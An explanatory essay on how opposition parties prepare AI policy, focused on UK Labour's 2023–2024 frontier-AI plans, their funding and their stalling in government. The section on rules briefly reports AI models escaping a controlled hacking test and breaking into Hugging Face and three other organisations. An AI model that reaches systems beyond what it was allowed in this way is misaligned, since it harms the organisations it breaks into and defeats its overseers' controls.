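# How Opposition Parties Prepare AI Policy Before Taking Power

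## What an opposition party can do about AI, and the rules it chooses among

An opposition party is one that does not control the government or, in the United States, the chamber of Congress in question. The hardest part of its position on artificial intelligence (AI) concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which a small number of companies build. The party has to decide whether to regulate those companies by law or let them continue making voluntary commitments. Voters also expect it to answer the questions AI raises about jobs, electricity bills and tax. It develops these policies without the officials who would later have to carry them out. The British Labour Party, Germany's Christian Democrats and the US Democrats have each done so in recent years, under constitutions that give a winning party very different amounts of power.

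### What opposition means in the three systems

In Britain, "the opposition" can mean every party outside the government or only the official opposition, which is generally the second-largest party in the House of Commons, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The official opposition appoints a "shadow" minister to face each real one. The Conservatives have been the official opposition since Labour won the election of July 2024. When an opposition wins, it usually takes over the government departments overnight, and in most cases it has a Commons majority that can pass its bills. A British party's plan for AI therefore faces few outside obstacles after a victory, and ministers can turn it into law if they still want to.

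German voters seldom give one party a majority in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, so the winner spends weeks or months negotiating a coalition agreement with one or more other parties and may have to give up promises it made in opposition. European Union law, including the EU's AI Act, also limits what any German government can change alone.

Americans elect their president and Congress separately. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate. They take control on 3 January 2027, but Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. He can veto any bill, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a minority can block them (the filibuster). Lawyers writing in the National Law Review concluded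 that separate AI bills will need Republican support, or will have to be added to bills that Congress must pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation.

In January the Democrats will gain control of the committees, which gives them the chairs, the hearing calendar and the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. They will be able to make an AI executive testify under oath well before they can make the company obey a new rule.

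### From a remark to a draft law

A party's first position on AI is often a remark by one of its spokespeople, which is quick to make and binds nobody. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Elizabeth Warren is the committee's ranking member, meaning its senior member from the minority party, who often becomes the next chair. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), she said that "Congress has an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation", without committing her party to any particular law.

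Some parties then set up an internal commission, a group of members who hear from experts and companies for some months. A commission teaches a few legislators the subject and lets the leadership put off a choice that would divide the party.

Letters and draft bills commit a party to more, because the party has to choose specific words and numbers. An opposition can only ask companies to act. Democratic leaders on House committees have asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. A draft bill can go into more detail. Representative Lori Trahan has released her CLAIM Act, on harm that AI systems cause, as a discussion draft, the text of a bill that a legislator publishes for comment before introducing it.

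In Britain and Germany the next step is the manifesto, the party's election programme. In Britain, a manifesto pledge can later help a bill through the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. Under the Salisbury Convention, peers should not reject a government bill that carries out a commitment in the governing party's manifesto, as London Business News explains in *Lords accused of risking veterans’ protection as Troubles legislation faces fresh threat*. In November 2026, for example, the Conservatives in the Lords said they would not oppose votes at 16 because Labour had promised them, as Llewelyn reported in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*. Peers can still try to delay a bill, and the convention helps only if the bill matches the promise. A party that pledged one vague sentence on AI can expect more argument over whether its bill qualifies.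 Labour's 2024 pledge of binding regulation for the companies building the most powerful models was about one sentence long.

Before an election, a British opposition may also talk to the civil service. The Institute for Government's *Access talks with the civil service* explains how these meetings work. The leader of the opposition writes to the prime minister for permission, which has come between two and 16 months before polling day. In 2017 Labour had 51 days. Officials may ask about the implications of a policy but may not give advice on it. A permanent secretary (the top official in a department) can still use these questions to raise worries about whether a plan would work. Shadow ministers have sometimes handed over bills drafted privately, some by lawyers they had paid. Officials also study each party's manifesto and write briefs for possible new ministers.

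Parties differ most in how much time they have between winning and governing. A British party has one night, while a German party has the length of the coalition talks, when it rewrites its programme with its new partners. The Democrats have two months, and by early December they had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee on AI or what the main bill should contain.

### What the party lacks, and who supplies it

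A government that wants an AI law has civil servants to draft it, intelligence agencies to brief ministers, and technical staff who have tested the systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, tests frontier AI with the companies' voluntary cooperation. Shadow ministers see its confidential findings, like other classified material, only if the government decides to brief them. Access talks do little to close the gap because, in the Institute for Government's experience, representatives of all but the largest public bodies are unlikely to take part directly. Some bodies have talked to oppositions on their own initiative, but Treasury officials criticised Mervyn King for doing so when he was governor of the Bank of England.

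An American minority party is better off because its members sit on committees with professional staff, and those on the relevant committees can attend classified briefings. But the party cannot direct a federal agency to test a model or write a rule.

Public money pays for some of the missing work. The main British scheme is Short Money, which the House of Commons pays to opposition parties for research and for "developing and communicating alternative policies", though not for campaigning. The House of Commons Members Estimate Committee's *Consolidated list of provisions of the Resolutions of the House* (2026) gives the formula for 2025/26: £22,853.25 for each seat the party won at the last election and £45.64 for every 200 votes, plus £1,064,739.30 to run the office of the leader of the opposition. An official opposition with 100 seats and five million votes would get about £4.5 million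 a year. Labour received £7.6 million in 2023–24, the last full year before it took office, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024). That money had to cover every policy area, not only AI.

A party also loses its Short Money when it enters government. The Liberal Democrats lost theirs when they joined a coalition in 2010 and had to cut the research staff in their central office, according to the Institute for Government's *Rules for funding for political parties*. So a party can lose some of the people who understand its plan just as it gains the power to act on it. German parties keep their main state subsidy whether or not they are in office. In 2024 it paid €1.18 for each of a party's first four million votes, €0.97 for each vote after that, and €0.45 for every euro of eligible private gifts.

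Outsiders supply the rest. Think tanks write proposals and lend their experts. Companies and consultancies sometimes second staff to politicians and keep paying their salaries. The companies that train frontier AI know their own systems best, so a party that wants a workable rule will probably consult the firms it means to regulate. Campaign groups can even write the bill. ControlAI, a British non-profit, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). Any MP can use this route, in opposition or not. None of these helpers is neutral, and a party with a handful of researchers can check little of what they tell it.

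### The rules on offer

Events between July and September 2026 made the choice more urgent. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the models connected to the internet. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned, as NDTV reported, that AI could kill all humans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down. At the end of the month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with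 Trump that relied mainly on voluntary steps, such as using internal and external auditors. Trump has called the approach "self-policing".

That accord is an example of the mildest option, the voluntary commitment. A company might promise to let an outside body test its next model. If it breaks that promise, it may be embarrassed, but no regulator can fine it. Voluntary commitments are quick to make and don't need a parliamentary majority.

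Incident reporting rules require companies to tell the government when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Under a 48-hour rule, a company that finds on Monday morning that its agents have broken into another firm's servers must report it by Wednesday morning. The rule is inexpensive and gives officials facts they would otherwise read in the press. But it works only if the company notices the incident, and only after something has gone wrong.

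In an independent audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety practices, with access to the developer's systems and records. An auditor might find that an agent inside a company's test environment can reach the internet, which is close to the mistake Anthropic reported. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants audits before a model's release. But the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, so an audit only of models ready for release might well have missed the danger. Continuous evaluation, another idea before Congress, would be more likely to catch it but would cost more.

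Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm that a product causes. With a clear liability law, the owner of a hacked website could sue the developer of the agents that hacked it. Trahan's draft would let people sue when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Liability doesn't require the government to predict what will go wrong, because the prospect of a large bill gives companies their own reason to be careful. But courts act after the damage, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

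Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before building or releasing a system. One Democratic proposal would create a federal charter for AI companies, modelled on the charter a bank needs before it can open. A licensing office could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it, but to do that well it would need staff who can judge the model, and such people are scarce and expensive. Critics also fear that the largest companies would find the paperwork easiest and end up with less competition.

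A pause stops development for a time, while a ban forbids some kind of system altogether. The usual target of a ban is superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on further development until the United States has safety rules. A ban is difficult to write because the law must define something that does not yet exist. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its capacity to damage national security by evading or disabling the human authorities. It would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could go into building such a system, but someone would still have to decide when a precursor had become dangerous. Another objection is that other countries would continue development. The Cabinet Office raised it when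 rejecting a narrower idea, an emergency "kill switch" that would let ministers shut down AI systems or data centres. It argued that blocking access in Britain would not stop others from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere.

A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject, so lawmakers must choose who makes the rules. If California required a safety report and Congress then passed a preemptive law that did not, a company in California could stop writing the report. Developers would rather follow one national rule than fifty, and a strong national rule might be a fair exchange for the state ones. Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a floor that states may build on. Congress has not settled the question.

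### Who pays for parties, and under what limits

Developers can also reach a party through its bank account, and the three countries police that route in quite different ways.

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on gifts | No general limit. Donors must be on a UK electoral register, or be UK-registered companies or certain other bodies such as trade unions | No upper limit | One person may give $3,500 to a candidate per election and $44,300 a year to a national party committee. No limit on gifts to super PACs |
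| Limits on spending | £54,010 for each constituency a party contests, or just over £34 million for all 632 in Great Britain, in the year before polling day | None | None on parties or super PACs. Presidential candidates who accept public funds face a limit |
| Disclosure | Parties report gifts above £11,180 every quarter | Parties report gifts above €35,000 at once, and name donors of more than €10,000 in their accounts | Candidates and parties disclose gifts and spending |

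A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Companies may give to super PACs, according to *Contribution limits* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign law. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the legal cap on what parties could spend in coordination with their own candidates, as the FEC explained in *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026).

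Under the British spending limits, which the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* describes, parties do not have to count staff pay as election spending. A donor can therefore give a party any amount to hire policy researchers, and their salaries will not count towards its £34 million limit. The government plans to cap gifts from British voters living abroad at £100,000 a year and to ban gifts in cryptocurrency. *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026) reports that the government's bill was still before the Lords in late November and that the version the Commons passed had no general cap on donations.

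In Germany the remaining safeguard is disclosure. The president of the Bundestag publishes each gift above €35,000 with the donor's name (Deutscher Bundestag, *Veröffentlichung von Spenden*, 2026). Disclosure has not kept the sums down. According to LobbyControl's *Musk, Strohmänner und Spendenvereine im Bundestagswahlkampf 2025*, parties took a record of almost €24 million in gifts above the threshold between the collapse of the governing coalition in November 2024 and the February 2025 election. Transparency Deutschland, an anti-corruption group, asks for a ceiling of €50,000 a year in its entry in the Lobbyregister (2026), the official register of lobbyists.

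### Where the choices pull against each other

Voters lean towards caution on AI. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought it was developing "too fast", and in an October survey 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation. The industry and Trump both stress growth and competition with China. A party that hopes to govern also wants investment and jobs, and it gets much of its information about the cost of a safety rule from the companies that would pay it.

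Parties have far fewer donors than voters, and donors are easier to disappoint. The Electoral Reform Society calculated in *Two individuals account for a third of all political donations* (2026) that two people gave £7 million of the £20.8 million British parties received in private donations in the first three months of 2026. A donation does not prove that a policy followed from it. A change in a party's text after the money arrived is stronger evidence of influence, while a promise the party kept although donors disliked it is evidence against it.

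Democrats agree that AI needs guardrails but disagree about licensing, charters, liability and taxation, so a more specific bill is likely to lose more Democratic support. A vague promise keeps a party united until it takes office, but then gives its ministers or committee chairs very little to start from.

The Democrats also have to decide how long to wait. Bipartisan bills have the best chance in the next Congress, but passing them means accepting what enough Republicans will vote for and Trump will sign. Some campaigners think this concedes too much too early. The group Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write a better law. A party that holds out for a friendlier president will wait until January 2029 at the earliest, and without a halt, companies will keep training new models in the meantime.

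## The UK Labour Party's AI plans in opposition, 2023–2024

Labour worked out most of its position on frontier AI in its last year as Britain's official opposition, which ended in July 2024. In spring 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had published a white paper on AI that proposed five principles for companies, such as safety and accountability, but the government did not at first put them into law, as Lloyd (2023) explained in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*. Labour wanted firmer rules, and over the next year its spokespeople called for licences, then a list of legal duties, then a statutory code. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation" without describing it. Nearly all the detail came in interviews and speeches.

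### Powell's licence, June 2023

In early June 2023 Lucy Powell, the shadow culture secretary, told the Guardian that developers should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. She was concerned about "the lack of any regulation of the large language models", the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and wanted rules on how companies built, managed and controlled them. She suggested that a public agency outside ministers' day-to-day control could issue the licences, as happens in medicines and nuclear power.

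A drug company needs approval for each product before selling it, while a nuclear operator needs a licence for its site before it starts building. If Parliament copied the medicines system, a company could train a model and then ask permission to release it, whereas under the nuclear system it would need permission before training began. A licence to "work on" advanced AI sounds closer to the much stricter nuclear system, but Powell offered both as examples and did not choose between them.

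Powell had trouble explaining the plan that same day on *The World at One*, a BBC radio news programme. Hardman, assistant editor of the Spectator magazine, described the interview in *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck*. The presenter, Sarah Montague, asked why Labour had said so little about AI if it was so worried, and whether Sunak, who was in Washington to discuss the subject with President Biden, was already doing what Powell wanted. Powell replied that Sunak had come to the subject late and that his strategy was only two months old. When Montague asked how licensing would work, Powell said, "I don’t have all the answers to that regulatory framework". She said she would quickly set up a group to draw up "guard rails" with the government. Montague then asked if she had used ChatGPT or its rival Bard. Powell said she had asked for jokes about the Conservative Party and the chatbot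 had refused.

Hardman thought it a little unfair to single Powell out, since most MPs seemed to know very little about AI. She complained more broadly that Labour often attacked a policy by claiming the party would do the same thing better, without analysing the problem or explaining why it would be more competent. That was a fair criticism of the licence plan. Promising to consult experts is reasonable for a politician without officials, but Powell had settled on one of the strictest rules available before consulting them.

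Labour's AI plans also received favourable reviews. *Labour smartly focuses on real AI threats, not just sci-fi hypotheticals* (2023), a comment piece on LabourList, a news site for the party's supporters, criticised the government for refusing to create a single AI regulator. Ministers had divided the work among existing regulators that the writer considered overworked and underfunded. A licensing body would have partly filled that gap.

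### Kyle's three duties, November 2023

By the autumn Peter Kyle, the shadow science and technology secretary, was speaking for Labour on AI. On 2 November 2023, the second day of Sunak's international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Kyle announced what Labour would require of frontier developers. Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023) has the full list:

- Companies would have to report their intention to train models beyond certain capabilities.
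- They would have to carry out safety tests under independent oversight.
- They would have to protect their systems with strong information security.

Kyle's list did not include a licence. A licensing office can refuse an application, but a company that has reported a training run can continue it unless the law also gives someone the power to stop it, and Kyle announced no such power. He also proposed to regulate fewer developers. Powell had spoken of developers working on advanced AI, while Kyle promised to regulate "the small group of companies developing the most powerful AI models". His version would probably have had little effect on a university laboratory or a start-up building a customer-service chatbot.

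The reporting duty would be hard to apply because a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until the model has been trained. A law could require a forecast from the company or rely on something easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act uses computing power, with extra duties for general-purpose systems trained with very large amounts of it. Kyle does not seem to have said which method he preferred or where he would put the threshold. He also did not name the body that would oversee the tests.

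The information-security rule addressed the danger that a hostile state or criminal group would steal a model and run it without the developer's safeguards. Independent testing cannot prevent that, so the rule was a useful addition.

The two main parties disagreed more about when to regulate AI than about its risks. Sunak told the summit that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear war or a pandemic. He accepted that binding rules would probably be necessary one day but did not want to "rush". He preferred the agreement he announced at Bletchley, under which governments and companies would check new models before release. Lloyd reports that Kyle called him an "inaction man" who had told the public about threats to their way of life and then declined to legislate. The government replied that its new AI Safety Institute would lead research on the technology's risks. Labour did not object to the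 institute and later promised to keep it.

### A statutory code, February 2024

Three months later, in a BBC interview in February 2024, Kyle promised to move "from a voluntary code to a statutory code", according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. He said Labour would "compel by law" companies to give the government their test data, as quoted in TIME. He argued that legislators had been "behind the curve" on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

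At Bletchley, companies including Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed only to "co-operate" on testing before and after deploying a model. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* described Labour's proposals as going "significantly further". If a company's own tests showed that a model could help someone make a weapon, the company could decide how much to tell the government under the Bletchley agreement, but would have to give officials the results under Kyle's code. Kyle did not promise to publish the results.

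The code kept two of the November duties: notice of powerful new systems and tests under independent oversight. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a summary of the plan by the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond (2024), does not mention information security. The subject may be missing only because the summary is short, but Kyle did not return to it later either, at least in the coverage of his main speech before the election.

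In the same month Chi Onwurah, another shadow minister, promised support for open-source developers, who publish their software so that others can run and change it. ITPro's *Labour teases AI strategy plans ahead of 2024 general election* (2024) reported that she thought open-source AI could help in "democratizing" the technology. Labour did not explain how it would reconcile the two promises. Once a developer publishes a powerful model, anyone with a copy can change it, and the test results the developer gave the government may no longer describe the version in use.

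### The strategy and the manifesto sentence

In May 2024 Kyle told business leaders at a Labour dinner in London's Science Museum that they would see the party's AI strategy "in a couple of weeks' time". He said he was "formulating a plan for government" that would use their innovation and knowledge of the economy. Guests quoted in City A.M.'s *Labour to launch AI strategy within a 'couple of weeks'* wanted a clear plan that balanced regulation with innovation. The newspaper described Labour as having been "tight-lipped" about AI until then.

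Labour does not appear to have published the strategy before the election. Sunak called the vote on 22 May, within days of the dinner, and the party turned to its manifesto. Kyle's speech at London Tech Week on 12 June covered some of the same topics, but its safety proposals were more cautious than Powell's licence or even the November list. He said Labour would legislate for "the standards that are already in the voluntary code" and require frontier laboratories to release their safety data. Davies (2024) reported in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* that the party would also put the AI Safety Institute on a "statutory footing", so that a later government could not close it by an administrative decision.

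Kyle added that Labour did not "seek to disrupt the voluntary code". The law would make sure that companies kept to the code's standards and that new entrants to the market knew they had to meet them. Existing developers could take this as reassurance that they would mostly have to do what they had already promised, but they would no longer have been able to drop those promises when a competitor got ahead.

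Labour published its manifesto the next day. Half a sentence on page 35 of the Labour Party's *Change* (2024) covers frontier AI, committing the party to "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The other half promises to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The passage comes at the end of a paragraph on helping regulators approve new technologies faster, in the part of the manifesto about economic growth. Labour left out the reporting duty, the independent oversight, the test data and the AI Safety Institute, and it set no date and named no regulator.

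Labour's 2024 manifesto was much more specific about workers' rights than about AI. On page 45 it promised to carry out the party's plan for workers' rights "in full" and to introduce legislation within 100 days, a deadline that trade unions could check. From the AI pledge on page 35, a developer could be fairly sure only that the pledge applied to companies like itself.

Observers disagreed about how much the manifesto's half-sentence would change. Landi (2024), in *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants*, contrasted the manifesto with the Conservative government's reliance on existing regulators, for which it had set aside £100 million in February. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Labour victory the implications for data protection, AI and digital regulation*, wrote that Labour's position "broadly maintains the status quo" compared with the EU's much wider AI Act. Both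 readings are reasonable, because a bank or hospital using AI would have seen little difference under Labour, while a frontier developer would have faced its first binding rules. The newsletter Transformer expected Labour to formalise the commitments that companies had made at the Seoul AI summit that May, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and warned that companies would lobby to weaken the rules. After the election, the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

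### Data centres, public data and growth

Labour described its growth plans for AI more fully than its safety rules. It would support the AI sector through its industrial strategy and remove planning barriers to data centres, the large buildings full of computers used to train and run AI. Kyle proposed to classify them as nationally significant infrastructure, which would move decisions from local councils to ministers, and to allow more of them on the green belt, the protected land around cities. Many would go on previously developed sites there (UKTN, 2024). The government had recently refused one on a former quarry beside the M25 motorway, partly because it might spoil the view from the bridges, according to City A.M.'s *What's in Labour's tech manifesto*.

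In its 2024 manifesto, Labour treated data centres mainly as a planning problem. It did not say in the AI paragraph where they would get their electricity or who would pay to connect them to the grid, and it dealt with household energy bills in a separate chapter on clean power. By 2026, in contrast, American politicians were arguing about data centres and electricity bills together.

Labour proposed two new public bodies. The National Data Library would bring together existing research programmes and make public data easier to use, with safeguards. A scientist developing a tool to read medical scans, for example, might apply to one place for data held by several agencies. The Regulatory Innovation Office would help regulators update their rules, speed up approvals and deal with questions that involved more than one of them. It was not the AI regulator that the commentator on LabourList had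 wanted, and Labour did not give it the task of enforcing rules on frontier developers.

Labour also promised ten-year budgets for major research institutions and simpler rules for small companies that wanted government contracts. Kyle told business leaders in March that he hoped to support "the next 10 DeepMinds", a reference to the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Shortly before the election, 50 technology groups and sector leaders signed a letter endorsing Labour. The signatories had good reason to prefer the specific growth plans to a regulation whose cost they could not yet estimate.

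### Jobs and workers' rights

Labour's promises on AI at work dealt mostly with surveillance and offered less to workers whose jobs AI might replace. Employers already use software to grade call-centre staff on how closely they follow a script, and Labour committed to requiring employers to consult workers before introducing new surveillance technology. It also promised to "protect good jobs", but TIME found few details of how, beyond talking to workers. In a government poll of more than 4,000 people in August 2023, 45% had named job losses among the biggest risks of AI.

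Labour's wider plans for employment law might have helped some of those workers. It promised to end "fire and rehire", in which an employer dismisses staff and offers them their jobs back on worse terms, and to protect employees from unfair dismissal from their first day. It also guaranteed 18- to 21-year-olds training, an apprenticeship or help in finding work. But the manifesto's section on employment rights did not mention AI or set aside money to retrain people who might lose their jobs to it.

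Labour also opposed the Conservative government's plan to weaken data-protection law through a data bill. The law requires British employers who introduce monitoring software to assess its effects on privacy, and gives workers the right to know whether their employer is watching them or making automated decisions about them. A LabourList writer considered these protections a more immediate issue than the distant dangers that dominated much of the debate. Nicola Smith of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, welcomed Labour's promise to consult workers, saying the Conservatives had shut them out.

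### Who supplied ideas, staff and money

Labour drew on several outside groups, including Labour Together, a think tank close to the party. Kirsty Innes, its director of technology policy, wanted Britain to find a "middle ground" between a hands-off American approach and a heavily regulated European one. She also warned against slow legislation, pointing out that the Online Safety Act, a law against harmful internet content, had taken six years from proposal to signature. Transformer relayed a report that Innes was "effectively writing the party's AI policy". Her public views fit the narrow regulation that Labour chose, but the report is second-hand and doesn't establish which parts of the policy she wrote.

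The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former Labour prime minister, pressed the party to adopt AI faster, above all in public services. Dunn (2026) reported in *The silent coup* that the institute's main funder is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American software company Oracle. Ellison had a commercial interest in governments buying more software and data-centre services, which Oracle sells. Blair seemed to think Labour was not listening enough, and said on a podcast in June 2024 that he was "constantly" telling the party that the technology revolution was not "an afterthought".

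Kyle had to declare outside support in Parliament's Register of Members' Interests. His entries most relevant to technology policy, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests*, total about £118,000.

| Who paid | What for | Value | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tony Blair Institute | Travel and accommodation for a science and technology policy programme in Brussels | £1,694 | 23–25 October 2023 |
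| Public Digital, a consultancy | A secondee for Kyle's science and technology brief, four days a week | £33,280 | 8 January–8 April 2024 |
| Lord Sainsbury, a former Labour science minister | Flights, travel and accommodation for a visit to Washington and the West Coast | £10,906.62 | 2–14 February 2024 |
| Hakluyt, a corporate advisory firm | A driver between meetings in San Francisco | £2,758.95 | During the same visit |
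| Public Digital | A secondee on the same terms | £33,280 | 9 April–9 July 2024 |
| Faculty AI, a British AI company | A secondee for technical expertise and AI policy research, one day a week | £36,000 | 1 May–28 June 2024 |

Public Digital's figure works out at £640 per day of the secondee's time, and Faculty's at about £4,000. The register gives no reason for the difference, but Faculty may have used the rate it charges clients and Public Digital something nearer to salary cost. The pound figures are therefore a poor measure of influence. Public Digital's secondee was in the office for roughly 100 days over six months, compared with about nine days for Faculty's.

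Kyle also declared cash, including £75,000 in two gifts during 2023 from a private donor, Simon Ruddick, and £5,000 from the Communication Workers Union. Those entries do not connect the money with AI. All of this support was for one shadow minister, and it excludes gifts to the Labour Party itself.

One secondment caused a dispute after the election, when Emily Middleton, the Public Digital secondee, became a director general, one of the most senior grades in the civil service, in the department that Kyle now ran. In *Did the Civil Service Commission know about Emily Middleton’s “political activity”*, the former Conservative adviser Newman (2024) wrote that she had worked at Labour Together for ten months before the election, and asked whether the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, knew about her political work when it approved the post. Ministers replied that the appointment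 had followed the recruitment rules and that the commission had seen her full employment history (*Emily Middleton*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Staff from Faculty and the Blair institute also went to work in the department later, and critics told openDemocracy that they feared the government was outsourcing its AI policy (*Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*).

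### What the record can prove

The register shows that companies paid for some of Kyle's policy work and that he spent almost two weeks in the United States meeting politicians and technology firms. It does not record the advice he received, though some commentators have inferred it. In July 2024, Beetham wrote in *Chips with everything* that the Blair institute and Kyle's visit to Silicon Valley were the likeliest guides to the new government's technology policy, ahead of the "more measured" Labour Together. This was a forecast about the government, so it is weaker evidence of how Labour had written its plans in opposition.

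The dates give some limited evidence about whether outside groups influenced Kyle's policy. He had left out the licence by 2 November 2023, two months before the first secondee arrived. The Brussels trip with the Blair institute had ended eight days earlier, so a connection is possible, but a new spokesperson with different views is at least as good an explanation. Later, during his American visit, Kyle promised to compel companies to share test data, which is hard to read as a favour to the firms he was meeting.

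The evidence for industry influence is stronger for June 2024, when Kyle assured developers that he would not disrupt their voluntary code and Labour cut its AI plans to half a sentence in its manifesto. Both secondments had begun by then. But parties usually shorten their policies for a manifesto, and they have their own reasons to avoid details that opponents can attack. An earlier draft with a longer pledge, and a record of who asked for the cut, would settle the question, though neither seems to be public.

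The closest match between a think tank's proposal and Labour's manifesto was the national data library, which Onward, a Conservative think tank, had proposed before Labour adopted the idea. Labour Together suggested outlawing "nudification" tools, software that creates fake nude images. Labour considered this, but in its manifesto it promised to ban the creation of explicit deepfakes without mentioning the developers of the tools.

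Labour's best defence is that an opposition has no officials and must get its expertise from others. Powell's radio interview had shown what could happen to a shadow minister who announced a technical policy before learning how it would work. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told TIME that governments need to be in "constant conversation" with the industry and others to get the timing of a law right. An opposition that hopes to legislate soon after an election needs to do the same.

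Faculty was also a less awkward helper than a frontier developer would have been, since Labour's promised regulation would probably not have applied to it. But it could still gain from a government keen to buy AI for public services. The weak point in the defence is that Labour's public plans did not become more precise as the help increased. Kyle published his most detailed list before either secondee arrived. They may have prepared more in private, and according to Transformer, Politico reported that civil servants had begun drafting legislation for Labour before polling day. Voters could look up the value of the help from Faculty's adviser, but Kyle did not have to publish anything the adviser wrote.

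## What happened to Labour's AI pledge in government, 2024–2026

Labour took office in July 2024 with a large Commons majority, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill on frontier AI. No minister announced that the party had dropped its promise of binding regulation, but the bill missed one date after another, and by May 2026 it had disappeared from the government's programme. Labour's new prime minister is now asking other countries to agree to safeguards much like those the party once planned to impose by law at home.

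### The bill slips, July 2024 to May 2026

The first sign of delay was the cautious phrase "seek to establish" in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024. Ministers listed about 40 bills for the session, and none dealt with frontier AI. Nine days later Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for using AI to raise economic growth. Clifford had co-founded an investment company that backs technology start-ups and had helped Rishi Sunak organise the Bletchley summit.

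Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published on 13 January 2025, made 50 recommendations on growth, covering computing power, public data and "AI growth zones", where developers could build data centres more quickly. He regarded Britain's light regulation as an advantage and advised ministers to preserve it. He also wanted them to keep funding AISI, and he did not rule out a law for frontier developers. The government's safety policy still consisted of a single sentence when the plan came out.

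The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but had delayed it until the summer at the earliest, because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration. That month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. It continued to test frontier models. Kyle had promised before the election to give the institute a basis in law, but he never did.

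By June 2025, according to the Guardian, Kyle wanted to introduce a more comprehensive bill, which would also cover copyright, in the next session of Parliament. That session did not begin until May 2026. In September 2025 Keir Starmer, the prime minister, moved Kyle to another department and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. Later that month, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI and other technologies. A witness told Parliament's human rights committee of a rumour that the consultation on the AI bill would slip into the new year. The witness expected the bill to cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would have exempted the chatbots people were already using.

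Two years after Labour promised new rules for a handful of companies, the King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI regulation bill. Kendall's main proposal was instead the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses in any part of the economy test new products in "sandboxes", controlled trials in which a regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned in a debate on 4 June that a successful trial could lead ministers to set aside a law permanently (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

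### Burnham looks abroad

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI at first seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him. Burnham has since admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He gave the job to Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior AI minister under Starmer.

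After the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, ministers sounded more concerned. Louise Haigh, in effect the deputy prime minister, promised the Trades Union Congress in September that the government would "heed the warnings" of people working on the technology. LBC's *UK will ‘heed the warnings’ about AI risks* reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, cautioned against both complacency and hyperbole and pointed out that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China.

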